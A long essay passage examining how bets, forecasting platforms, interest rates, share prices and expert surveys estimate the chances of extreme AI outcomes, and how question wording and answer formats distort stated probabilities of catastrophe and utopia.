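Bettors can avoid part of the payout problem by choosing an event that most people would survive. The Manifold user scrooge mcduck created a series of markets on whether an AI disaster will kill at least 1,000 people, 10,000 people and so on before 2029. Deaths in wars and plagues roughly follow a power law, meaning that large events are rarer than small ones by a regular factor. If deaths in AI disasters did too, prices for the smaller disasters would help people estimate the chance of the largest. Many who fear extinction expect no such pattern, because a capable AI might stay harmless until it could kill everyone at once. The prices were also unreliable. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* found 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000, although the second event can't be more likely than the first because it includes at least 1,000 deaths.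 Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

Economic growth is the usual proxy for utopian outcomes. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, at any time up to the end of 2033, US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within about a year. The four-to-one odds imply a 20% chance only if a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whether or not that growth happens. If explosive growth halved the value of money to them, the same odds would be fair at a one-in-three chance.

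The terms deal with some of the problems of long bets. Neither side has to deposit the stakes, so the money isn't locked up, though each has to trust the other to pay. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk, where the money might be more useful than it would be to a person in a booming economy. But the bet counts only humans in the population, so output per person could also jump if many people died while machines kept producing.

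Caplan has also made a bet that covers both extremes. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he agrees to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. Ignoring changes in the value of money, Karnofsky should accept if he thinks the two outcomes together have more than a one-in-six chance. Karnofsky chose this form because he expected AI to change the economy dramatically but was undecided about the direction. The bet therefore doesn't show how likely he thinks each outcome is. It also leaves out extinction, since the stakes are void if either man dies before it is settled.

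### Forecasts without stakes

Metaculus doesn't use bets, but its scores have a similar weakness. A forecaster who cared only about their record should give extinction a 0% chance, because people can read the scores only if humanity survives. Across the five worlds, this strategy would move Paperclipalypse from 16.5% to zero and Singularia from 20% to 24%, the same as the market price when money keeps its full value. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus replied that it encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs on such questions. The 16.5% forecast suggests that many do. They also have less to lose by being honest than bettors, who would lose money.

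The figure is still hard to trust because it conflicts with another forecast on the same site. About 1,800 people have answered a question by jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, and the forecast is 1%. Paperclipalypse is a narrower event with an earlier deadline, so it cannot be more likely, yet its forecast is sixteen times as high. Astral Codex Ten pointed out the same contradiction in January 2024, when the figures were 11% and 1.5%, and suggested that different people might be answering the two questions. The scoring problem can't easily explain the gap because it affects both questions. Some forecasters may also have taken Paperclipalypse to mean any future in which AI goes terribly wrong.

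Other Metaculus forecasts fit the 1% better than the 16.5%. According to *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, users gave a 33% chance that at least a tenth of humanity will die within some five-year period this century, a 40% chance that AI would be the cause, and a 50% chance that such an AI disaster would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying these gives 6.6%. Users also gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell that far for any reason, which brings the chance of extinction through AI to about 1.5%. The calculation is rough, but it gives some reason to treat the 16.5% as the outlier.

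Some Metaculus users give human extinction a far higher probability than the site's headline figures. On the question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median forecast among 70 forecasters was 1%, but the mean was 13.2%.

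## Interest rates as a measure of both extremes

Few people bet on utopia or extinction, but nearly everyone decides how much to save, and expecting either outcome is a reason to save less. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little need to put money aside now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has little use for long-term savings. If many people think this way, they lend less and borrowers have to pay higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting either extreme should raise long-term real (after-inflation) interest rates.

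The government bond market is far larger than any prediction platform. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when the argument first appeared in January 2023, so moving bond prices would take more money than moving a price on Manifold.

### Why either extreme raises the rate

The argument uses a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction as a separate term, it is

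*r* = *ρ* + *h* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, and *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year. The yearly chance of extinction is *h*, the yearly growth of consumption per person is *g*, and *γ* is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone whose consumption grows by 1% values an additional dollar about 1% less.

A lender who gives up a dollar today gets back 1 + *r* dollars in a year, where *r* is the interest rate. The interest has to compensate the lender for waiting when they would rather have the money now, for the chance that they die before spending it, and for the chance that they will be richer by then and need it less.

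Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction. The real rate is then 3%. If people come to expect a 3% yearly chance of extinction, the rate rises to 6%. It also rises to 6% if they expect growth of 5% and no extinction, or growth of 3.5% and a 1.5% yearly chance of extinction. An economist who saw only the rise could not tell whether higher expected growth, extinction risk or both had caused it.

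A 3% yearly risk of extinction is very high, since it implies a 60% chance of extinction within 30 years. The median AI expert in the XPT gave extinction from AI a 3% chance by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.04% a year, which would add only 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate. Even the 20% that the concerned group gave in FRI's adversarial collaboration would add just 0.3 points. But the 5% growth that LEAP's median expert predicted for 2050 under rapid AI progress would add three points if people were sure of it. Low interest rates are therefore little evidence against extinction risks of the size most forecasters estimate.

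### What investors seemed to expect in 2023

Chow and colleagues considered more dramatic outcomes, defining the good extreme as world economic growth of more than 30% a year and the bad one as human extinction. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the formula would give a real rate of 31%. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

In their original essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accounted for uncertainty with a model in which transformative AI might arrive in any year. They assumed it had a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise growth to 30%. The table gives the resulting increase in the 30-year real rate.

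| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |

Raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moved the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The change is small because savings would be almost as useless to people made rich by AI as to people killed by it. After 15 years of 30% growth, people would be about 51 times as rich, and with *γ* at 1 an extra dollar would be worth 2% of what it is worth to them today.

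Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave transformative AI a very low chance of arriving within ten years, and not a particularly high chance even within 30 to 50 years. If investors were wrong, anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

This conclusion depends on whether interest rates follow expectations of growth. Chow and colleagues tested that with professional forecasts of ten-year growth from 89 countries. Where forecasters expected GDP growth to be one percentage point higher, real rates on inflation-linked bonds were 0.6 points higher. When they calculated real rates from ordinary bonds instead, which covered many more countries, the difference was only 0.19 points. Comparisons of changes over time gave an average of about 0.5. So *γ* may be closer to a half than to one, in which case expecting growth of 5% instead of 2% would add 1.5 points to real rates rather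 than three. Growth expectations also accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in rates. Rates do seem to rise with expected growth when growth is in the ordinary range, but applying that relationship to 30% growth is a large extrapolation.

There is less evidence on extinction. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Individuals evidently prepare less for a future they don't expect to see. But Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how a shared fear of extinction affects interest rates.

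### Bond yields around AI releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so another approach is to measure how rates change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It tracks bond yields for up to 30 trading days before and after each release. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until it is repaid.

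Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect either extreme. The fall tended to start 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates to check whether this was chance. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance alone would produce results as strong as theirs about 4% of the time when they looked 15 days either side of a release, and 13% of the time when they looked 30 days either side. They also divided the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when general AI will arrive. The forecast date became earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13, and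 the fall in yields was concentrated in the group of 17. Even this result becomes statistically insignificant when some combinations of two or three dates are dropped, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The falls also probably did not last. Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered long-term rates by three points, yet the 30-year real rate was more than a point higher in early 2026 than at the end of 2022. Either other forces raised rates by around four points or, more plausibly, much of each fall faded.

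In the simplest model, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or abundance so great that money is no longer useful. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that chance would add up to almost three percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 3%. That is hard to reconcile with the real interest rate at the time, which was 1.6%.

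Andrews and Farboodi also test whether a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could fully explain the changes in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds are equally worthless after extinction, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed too, possibly expectations of inflation.

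Another possibility is that the bonds themselves became safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would help the US government repay its debts, which would lower the return investors demand. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change.

### Who saves, and what they are afraid of

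Most savers have probably never considered whether AI will make them rich or kill them, but Chow and colleagues argue that a few well-funded investors are enough to correct a price. If rates rose by three points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a fortune. This argument is good for the upside tail but weaker for sudden extinction, because the winners could not collect, and few pessimists seem to borrow heavily to spend the money beforehand. Interest rates are therefore probably a better measure of how likely investors think a utopian outcome is than of how likely they think extinction is.

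Only some people may share those hopes. If AI enriches shareholders while everyone else worries about their wages, the worried majority may save more and buy safe bonds. Chow and colleagues answer that rich investors have more influence on prices, and that growth of 30% could hardly happen without wide benefits. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a more recent model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that competition to own wealth before AI arrives could raise rates well ahead of any breakthrough. Whether rates rise or fall evidently depends on who gains and how they respond.

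Inequality could explain why yields fell on good news about AI. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Open models might spread the gains more widely, though the two kinds of release also differ in other ways.

Uncertainty also weakens the original argument. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor tend to save more as a precaution, and economists allow for this by subtracting ½*γ*² times the variance of growth from the formula. If *γ* is 2 and growth has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by two percentage points. PIMCO, an investment firm that manages bonds and so has a financial stake in the question, argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that precautionary saving may lower rates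 in the medium term. Andrews and Farboodi's calculations suggest that such saving explains little of the fall in rates around releases.

Precautionary saving matters more for the downside tail, because it applies to any disaster that people expect to survive. People who fear that AI will leave them alive but poor should save more. Expecting a global catastrophe as FRI defines it, which could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, might therefore lower interest rates, while expecting extinction would raise them.

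Utopia might not raise interest rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth brings more of the same goods, an extra dollar soon loses its value, so people have less reason to save. But they have good reason to save if growth brings new goods they want very much, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of fast growth on interest rates, though not the effect of extinction risk.

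### The rise in rates during 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues first wrote. In an interview recorded in March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. By August it was above 3%, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). Expected inflation had stayed at about 2.4%, so ordinary bond yields rose almost entirely because real rates did.

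If changing expectations of AI explained the whole increase since 2022, about 1.4 points, the 2023 model would imply that investors had gone from ignoring transformative AI to giving it somewhat more than a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. But investors had other reasons to demand higher returns. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government's deficit for the year was heading for $1.9 trillion, more than eight times the value of those companies' bond sales. In October, Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* still attributed the rise to the technology companies.

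Borrowing on this scale raises rates even if nobody expects utopia, since a company will borrow to build a data centre if it expects a profit. Halperin agreed that the borrowing was probably already raising rates. He still thought rates were far too low for investors to be expecting growth of 30% within the next decade or two, but said that growth of 5% would be hard to detect. LEAP's median expert predicted 5% under rapid progress, so interest rates may not show whether investors agree with the panel.

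### Whether share prices can separate the two extremes

Extinction would make shares worthless, while a boom might make them very valuable. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) therefore proposes looking at both markets, because high interest rates together with high prices for AI-related assets would point to the good extreme.

A calculation shows why this is harder than it sounds. If a share in the whole economy pays a dividend of $1 next year, and the dividend then grows at the same rate as consumption, the share's price is $1 divided by *r* − *g*, ignoring risk. The table uses the earlier example, with *ρ* at 1%.

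| What people expect | Price if *γ* = 1 | Price if *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2%, no extinction | $100 | $33 |
| Growth of 2%, 3% yearly chance of extinction | $25 | $17 |
| Growth of 5%, no extinction | $100 | $17 |

If *γ* is 1, share prices distinguish the two extremes well, because they fall by three-quarters when people fear extinction and don't change when people expect a boom. If *γ* is 2, share prices halve in either case. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them, and the second effect can be larger.

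AI companies' share prices have further problems as a measure. Chow and colleagues note that a government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement around model releases in either the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, or the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several AI labs use. High share prices alongside high real interest rates would fit the good extreme better than the bad one, but would also fit an ordinary technology boom that companies are financing with debt.

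Companies' spending may be a better guide than interest rates to the upside alone. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025, and from forecasts that they would spend about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending implies that they expect a large boom, though some may just fear falling behind their rivals. But bankruptcy is a worry only if humanity survives, so an executive who gives extinction a 20% chance could sensibly approve the same data centre as one who gives it no chance.

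## How question format changes each probability

Anyone who asks people for a probability must decide whether to ask about one outcome or several, which examples to give and what form the answers should take. These choices can change the estimates for both utopian and catastrophic outcomes, possibly by different amounts. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9% when they divided 100% among five categories. About half of them later answered a separate question about extinction and disempowerment, and their mean answer was 16.2%.

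### Asking about extinction on its own

The organisers randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the separate question, and Katja Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* lists their wordings. In the main version, researchers gave the probability that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second version added the words "within the next 100 years". The third replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which limits the question to a loss of control.

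| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" as one of five categories | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the narrower question had the higher median. The medians exaggerate the difference, because the median moved from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rose from just below half to just above it. With groups of this size, the four-percentage-point gap in that share could be chance. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when about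 150 people answered each version, so the wording probably has some effect. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only the chance that extinction would follow.

Grace and colleagues describe the answers to all these questions as mostly consistent, which is true of the medians but not the means. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the mean for the main version of the extinction question as 16.2%, which is 1.8 times the mean for "extremely bad". Sampling error can't explain much of this difference, since everyone who answered the extinction question had also received the five-category one.

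A plausible reason is that the five probabilities must add up to 100%. A researcher who writes 60% in a question about extinction alone doesn't have to consider what the other 40% consists of. In the five-category question, the same 60% would leave only 40% for extremely good, on balance good, neutral and on balance bad outcomes, which might persuade the researcher to lower it.

Other differences between the two questions could also have raised the extinction question's mean. That question came at the end of the survey, after about half the respondents had rated how worrying they found eleven scenarios, such as AI-assisted dictatorship and engineered viruses. It also explicitly mentioned disempowerment, which some respondents might not count as "extremely bad". On the other hand, only the five-category question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist,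 which should have made its answers higher. The 7-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the format alone.

ESPAI has never included an equivalent standalone question about the upside tail, such as the probability that AI will cause an extremely large and lasting improvement in human life. The eleven scenarios had no hopeful counterparts either. A standalone question might raise the upside estimate as much as the downside one, or more. If it also multiplied the 23% mean for "extremely good" by 1.8, the result would be 41%.

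The comparison between the two extremes depends on which downside figure is used. In the five-category question, the mean probability of extremely good outcomes is 2.6 times the 9% mean for extremely bad ones. Replacing the 9% with the 16.2% from the standalone question lowers the ratio to 1.4, although the researchers and their beliefs are the same. The lower ratio compares an upside estimated alongside four other categories with a downside estimated on its own.

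Public debate mostly uses probabilities of bad outcomes from questions that don't also ask about good ones. In September 2026, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. People who hear only these numbers don't learn how likely the same researchers think a wonderful outcome is.

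### How the number of categories affects the answers

People who divide probability among a list of possibilities tend to spread it too evenly. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

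Their evidence comes from five studies. Two showed the bias both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. Two more showed that it weakens as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis, whose profession includes eliciting probabilities from other people, also showed the bias.

The wording of a question can have this effect even without a list. In 2003, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported on questions such as how likely Sunday is to be the hottest day of the week. One phrasing suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hottest or that it won't, and people start from one half. Another, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* explains, may lead them to compare Sunday with each of the other six days, and they start from one-seventh. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people still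 showed the bias when they could give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

A simple model shows what this could do to the two extremes. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of the person's evidence and an equal share for every category. With *K* categories and a weight *w* on the equal shares,

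stated probability = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* / *K*

ESPAI has five categories, so the equal share is 20%. The table shows an invented respondent for whom *w* is a quarter.

| Category | Belief | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.5% |
| On balance good | 35% | 31.25% |
| Neutral | 30% | 27.5% |
| On balance bad | 20% | 20% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 8.75% |

The five-category format raises both extremes because both start below 20%, but it raises the smaller one more. This respondent believes an extremely good outcome is twice as likely as an extremely bad one, but their answers suggest they believe it is only 1.4 times as likely. For someone who believes an extremely good outcome has a 40% chance, the format would lower the reported probability to 35% while still raising a small probability of an extremely bad outcome. Most AI researchers give the extremely bad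 category less than 20%, so the format probably inflates that probability for most of them. Its effect on the extremely good category varies more from person to person.

A question about extinction alone has two possible outcomes, yes and no, so the equal share is 50%. The same respondent would then state 16.25% for the extremely bad outcome, and 20% for the extremely good outcome if asked about it alone. Anyone who compared the 12.5% for the good outcome from the five-category question with the 16.25% for the bad outcome asked alone would conclude that this person thinks disaster is more likely than utopia, when the person actually thinks utopia is more likely.

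The stated figures of 8.75% and 16.25% are close to ESPAI's means of 9% and 16.2%, but a different choice of *w* would have given different figures, so the match doesn't confirm the model. The medians are evidence against it. If every researcher were pulled towards equal shares in this way, the median would also be higher when the question was asked alone, but it was 5% in both cases. Either the pull affects only some researchers or something else raised the mean.

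Metaculus forecasts fit the model even less well. The pull towards equal shares should make forecasts higher in a yes-or-no question, where an equal share is a half, than in a question with five options, where it is a fifth. Yet users gave AI-caused extinction 16.5% when it was one of five options, and extinction from any cause only 1% in a yes-or-no question. To raise a belief of 1% to 16.5%, they would have had to give the equal shares a weight of about 80% and their own beliefs only about 20%.

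### How much of each outcome the question describes

Psychologists have a related explanation for why a detailed description seems more probable than a vague one. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people judge the probability of descriptions, not of events themselves. They weigh the evidence that comes to mind for one description against the evidence for the alternative:

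judged probability = support for the outcome / (support for the outcome + support for the alternative)

Describing an outcome in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, brings more evidence to mind and can make the outcome seem more likely. For example, people judge that someone is more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

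One objection is that people may take the researcher's mention of heart disease as a hint that it is common. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each person to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could take the digit as a hint from the researchers, but the estimates for the different numbers of children still added up to more than 100%.

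Suppose someone's support for extinction is 1 and for "anything else" is 9. They will judge extinction to have a 10% chance. If the questioner replaces "anything else" with four specific futures, and thinking about them raises their total support to 15, the probability of extinction falls to 1/16, or about 6%. If the questioner instead spells out several routes to extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, a war between machines and a slow loss of control, and this doubles the support for extinction to 2, its probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

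This theory also predicts that researchers will give a higher probability when asked directly about extinction, because the direct question leaves out the four alternatives to an extremely bad outcome that the five-category question describes. The direct question also describes the bad outcome more fully by adding disempowerment to extinction. The theory could explain the effect of naming loss of control as the cause too, although that wording replaces a general cause with a particular one instead of listing several.

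The theory implies that a yes-or-no question doesn't bias people towards either answer. If people on average give extinction a 10% chance, they should give survival 90%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people give an event and its opposite sometimes add up to more than 100% and sometimes to less. Asking how likely humanity is to survive AI might therefore produce a different estimate of extinction from asking how likely humanity is to die out. Organisers of AI surveys almost always ask about the disaster.

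None of these experiments was about AI. Knowledge weakens partition dependence, and AI researchers know a lot about machine learning, but nobody has experience of HLMI's long-run effects. Expertise also doesn't protect these researchers from format effects when they forecast HLMI's arrival. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the researchers in which year HLMI would have a given chance of existing, and the other half how likely it was to exist by a given year. In each half's combined forecast, the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years with the first wording and 34 years with the second.

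### A mild example for one extreme

ESPAI gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome and "human extinction" as an example of an extremely bad one. The good example is less extreme, because few outcomes could be worse than extinction but many could be better than rapid growth in flourishing, some of which has arguably happened since 1800. If respondents use the examples as thresholds, their upside estimates will include outcomes that are only fairly good, while their downside estimates will include only those about as bad as possible. This should raise the probability of the upside tail relative to the downside.

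The size of the effect depends on how seriously respondents take the examples. Grace notes that some people mentioned disasters other than extinction in their written comments, so at least some treated "extremely bad" as broader than its example. Others may have judged "extremely good" by those words alone and ignored the example. An experiment could test this by changing the bad example to "rapid decline in human flourishing", or the good one to "an end to disease, poverty and war", for a random half of respondents. ESPAI's organisers ran a similar test in 2023, when they added an example about biased AI systems to a question about safety research for half the respondents. It made no difference, but that question was about priorities, and the new example didn't change how extreme an answer had to be.

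Müller and Bostrom's survey gave no example of an extremely good outcome, but comparing it with surveys that did can't show whether the example changes the probability people give. Its respondents came from different groups, and it defined high-level machine intelligence as a lower level of ability than those surveys did.

A broad definition of catastrophe can also raise the probability that forecasters give to the downside. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger asked people working on the long-term risks of AI how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of AI safety failures. By that standard, a world in which everyone lives a long, rich and peaceful life can be a catastrophe if something vastly better was possible. The question follows Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe, but readers who see "existential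 risk" in the title may assume the answers are probabilities of extinction.

The thresholds can matter a lot. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that AI causes extinction, an 80% chance of a world far better than today's but far worse than the best possible, and a 10% chance of a world close to the best possible. She might also believe that any shortfall from the best possible world will be due to failures in AI safety.

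| What counts as the extremes | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in flourishing, extinction | 90% | 10% |
| Near-best future, extinction | 10% | 10% |
| Near-best future, anything far short of it | 10% | 90% |

A newspaper could report that she thinks utopia is nine times as likely as doom, or the reverse. The effect is probably smaller in real surveys, because not everyone considers middling futures so likely. But thresholds probably bias answers more than the number of categories does, because they change which events people are estimating, whereas partition dependence only distorts estimates of the same event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has no threshold for the good extreme, because FRI asked for the probability of catastrophe but asked for estimated quantities of health and growth.

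### Percentages and one-in-a-million answers

The largest reported effect of question format is on estimates of extinction risk. As part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, when asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

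FRI then surveyed the same people again. It showed them the probabilities of eight to ten other events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median probability fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was 600,000 times lower than before.

Karger thinks people who say "2%" often don't distinguish it from 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI. When the interviewer asked whether she saw no chance of extinction, she answered, in Karger's paraphrase, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%."

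The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered. The examples had some effect. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They seem to have meant "extremely unlikely" and picked whatever number on the list expressed that. If so, the 1 in 30 million estimate is no more considered than the 2% estimate.

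There is also reason to think the new figures were too low. The XPT's experts and superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's estimate for all causes combined, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, was 600 times lower.

Examples of rare events can raise an estimate as well as lower it. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure, which Karger recalled as about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is weak evidence, but it shows that such examples can improve accuracy.

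The form of the answer can mislead people too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks as "1 in X" with different values of X, because some readers see the bigger number and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. For probabilities below 1%, it recommends stating how many people in a fixed large number would be affected, such as 3 in 100,000, because percentages would need decimals.

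### Whether AI researchers have the same difficulty

If AI researchers also write 5% when they mean something like one in a million, ESPAI's results greatly overstate the probability they assign to extinction. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they do. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Many researchers entered 10% or 50%, and it is unclear what those answers would mean if 5% meant a minuscule chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI, and had presumably come across more examples of rare events, gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest.

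The last of these is the best argument, because it uses evidence from the researchers themselves. The first is weaker than it looks, because the members of the public in FRI's study also gave a median of 5% for extinction from all causes and soon afterwards accepted 1 in 15 million. Evidently people can answer 5% and then abandon it when the format changes. Grace's point about the 10% and 50% answers applies to the public as well, so it can't rule out the same problem among researchers. But researchers have far more training with numbers, and Grace also notes that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more accurate.

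Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether question format also affected the tournament's participants. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If experts' estimates fell by four orders of magnitude instead of six, the median AI expert's 3% would become 0.0003%.

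In the same discussion, someone proposed a way to separate the effects of the two changes. One group would see the probabilities of very rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would see the probabilities of common events in the "1 in X" form, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. Estimates of extinction should fall only in the first group if the rare examples caused the drop, and only in the second if the form of the answer did.

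In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, FRI has since listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among five topics for future work. Karger said in 2024 that his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment, and that among the first few hundred participants some methods had produced more accurate forecasts of rare events than others. He warned that the result might not hold up. No one seems to have published a replication of the original, surprising drop, either with the public or with experts.

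Question format affects the probabilities people give for catastrophic outcomes much more than those they give for good ones. People who give a wonderful outcome a 10% or 20% chance are using the range of probabilities they know from elections and weather forecasts, and seeing a list of rare accidents is unlikely to make them say 1 in 30 million. But FRI didn't ask the public about good outcomes, and someone who thinks utopia is a fantasy might give it 2% without the list and one in a million with it.

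### Answer ranges and averages

Some surveys give people ranges to choose from instead of asking for a number. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They adapted ESPAI's main extinction question, told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges. They counted each answer as the midpoint of its range.

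| Range | Score |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | 30% |
| 40–60% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 70% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | 97.5% |

The 89 people who answered both before and after the event had a median of 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards. The median had to be one of the seven scores, so it rose by 20 points while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people gave the same answer both times. The choice of event explains much of the difference from ESPAI's median of 5%, because people who go to hear the co-author of such a book are more likely than most to share his concern, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

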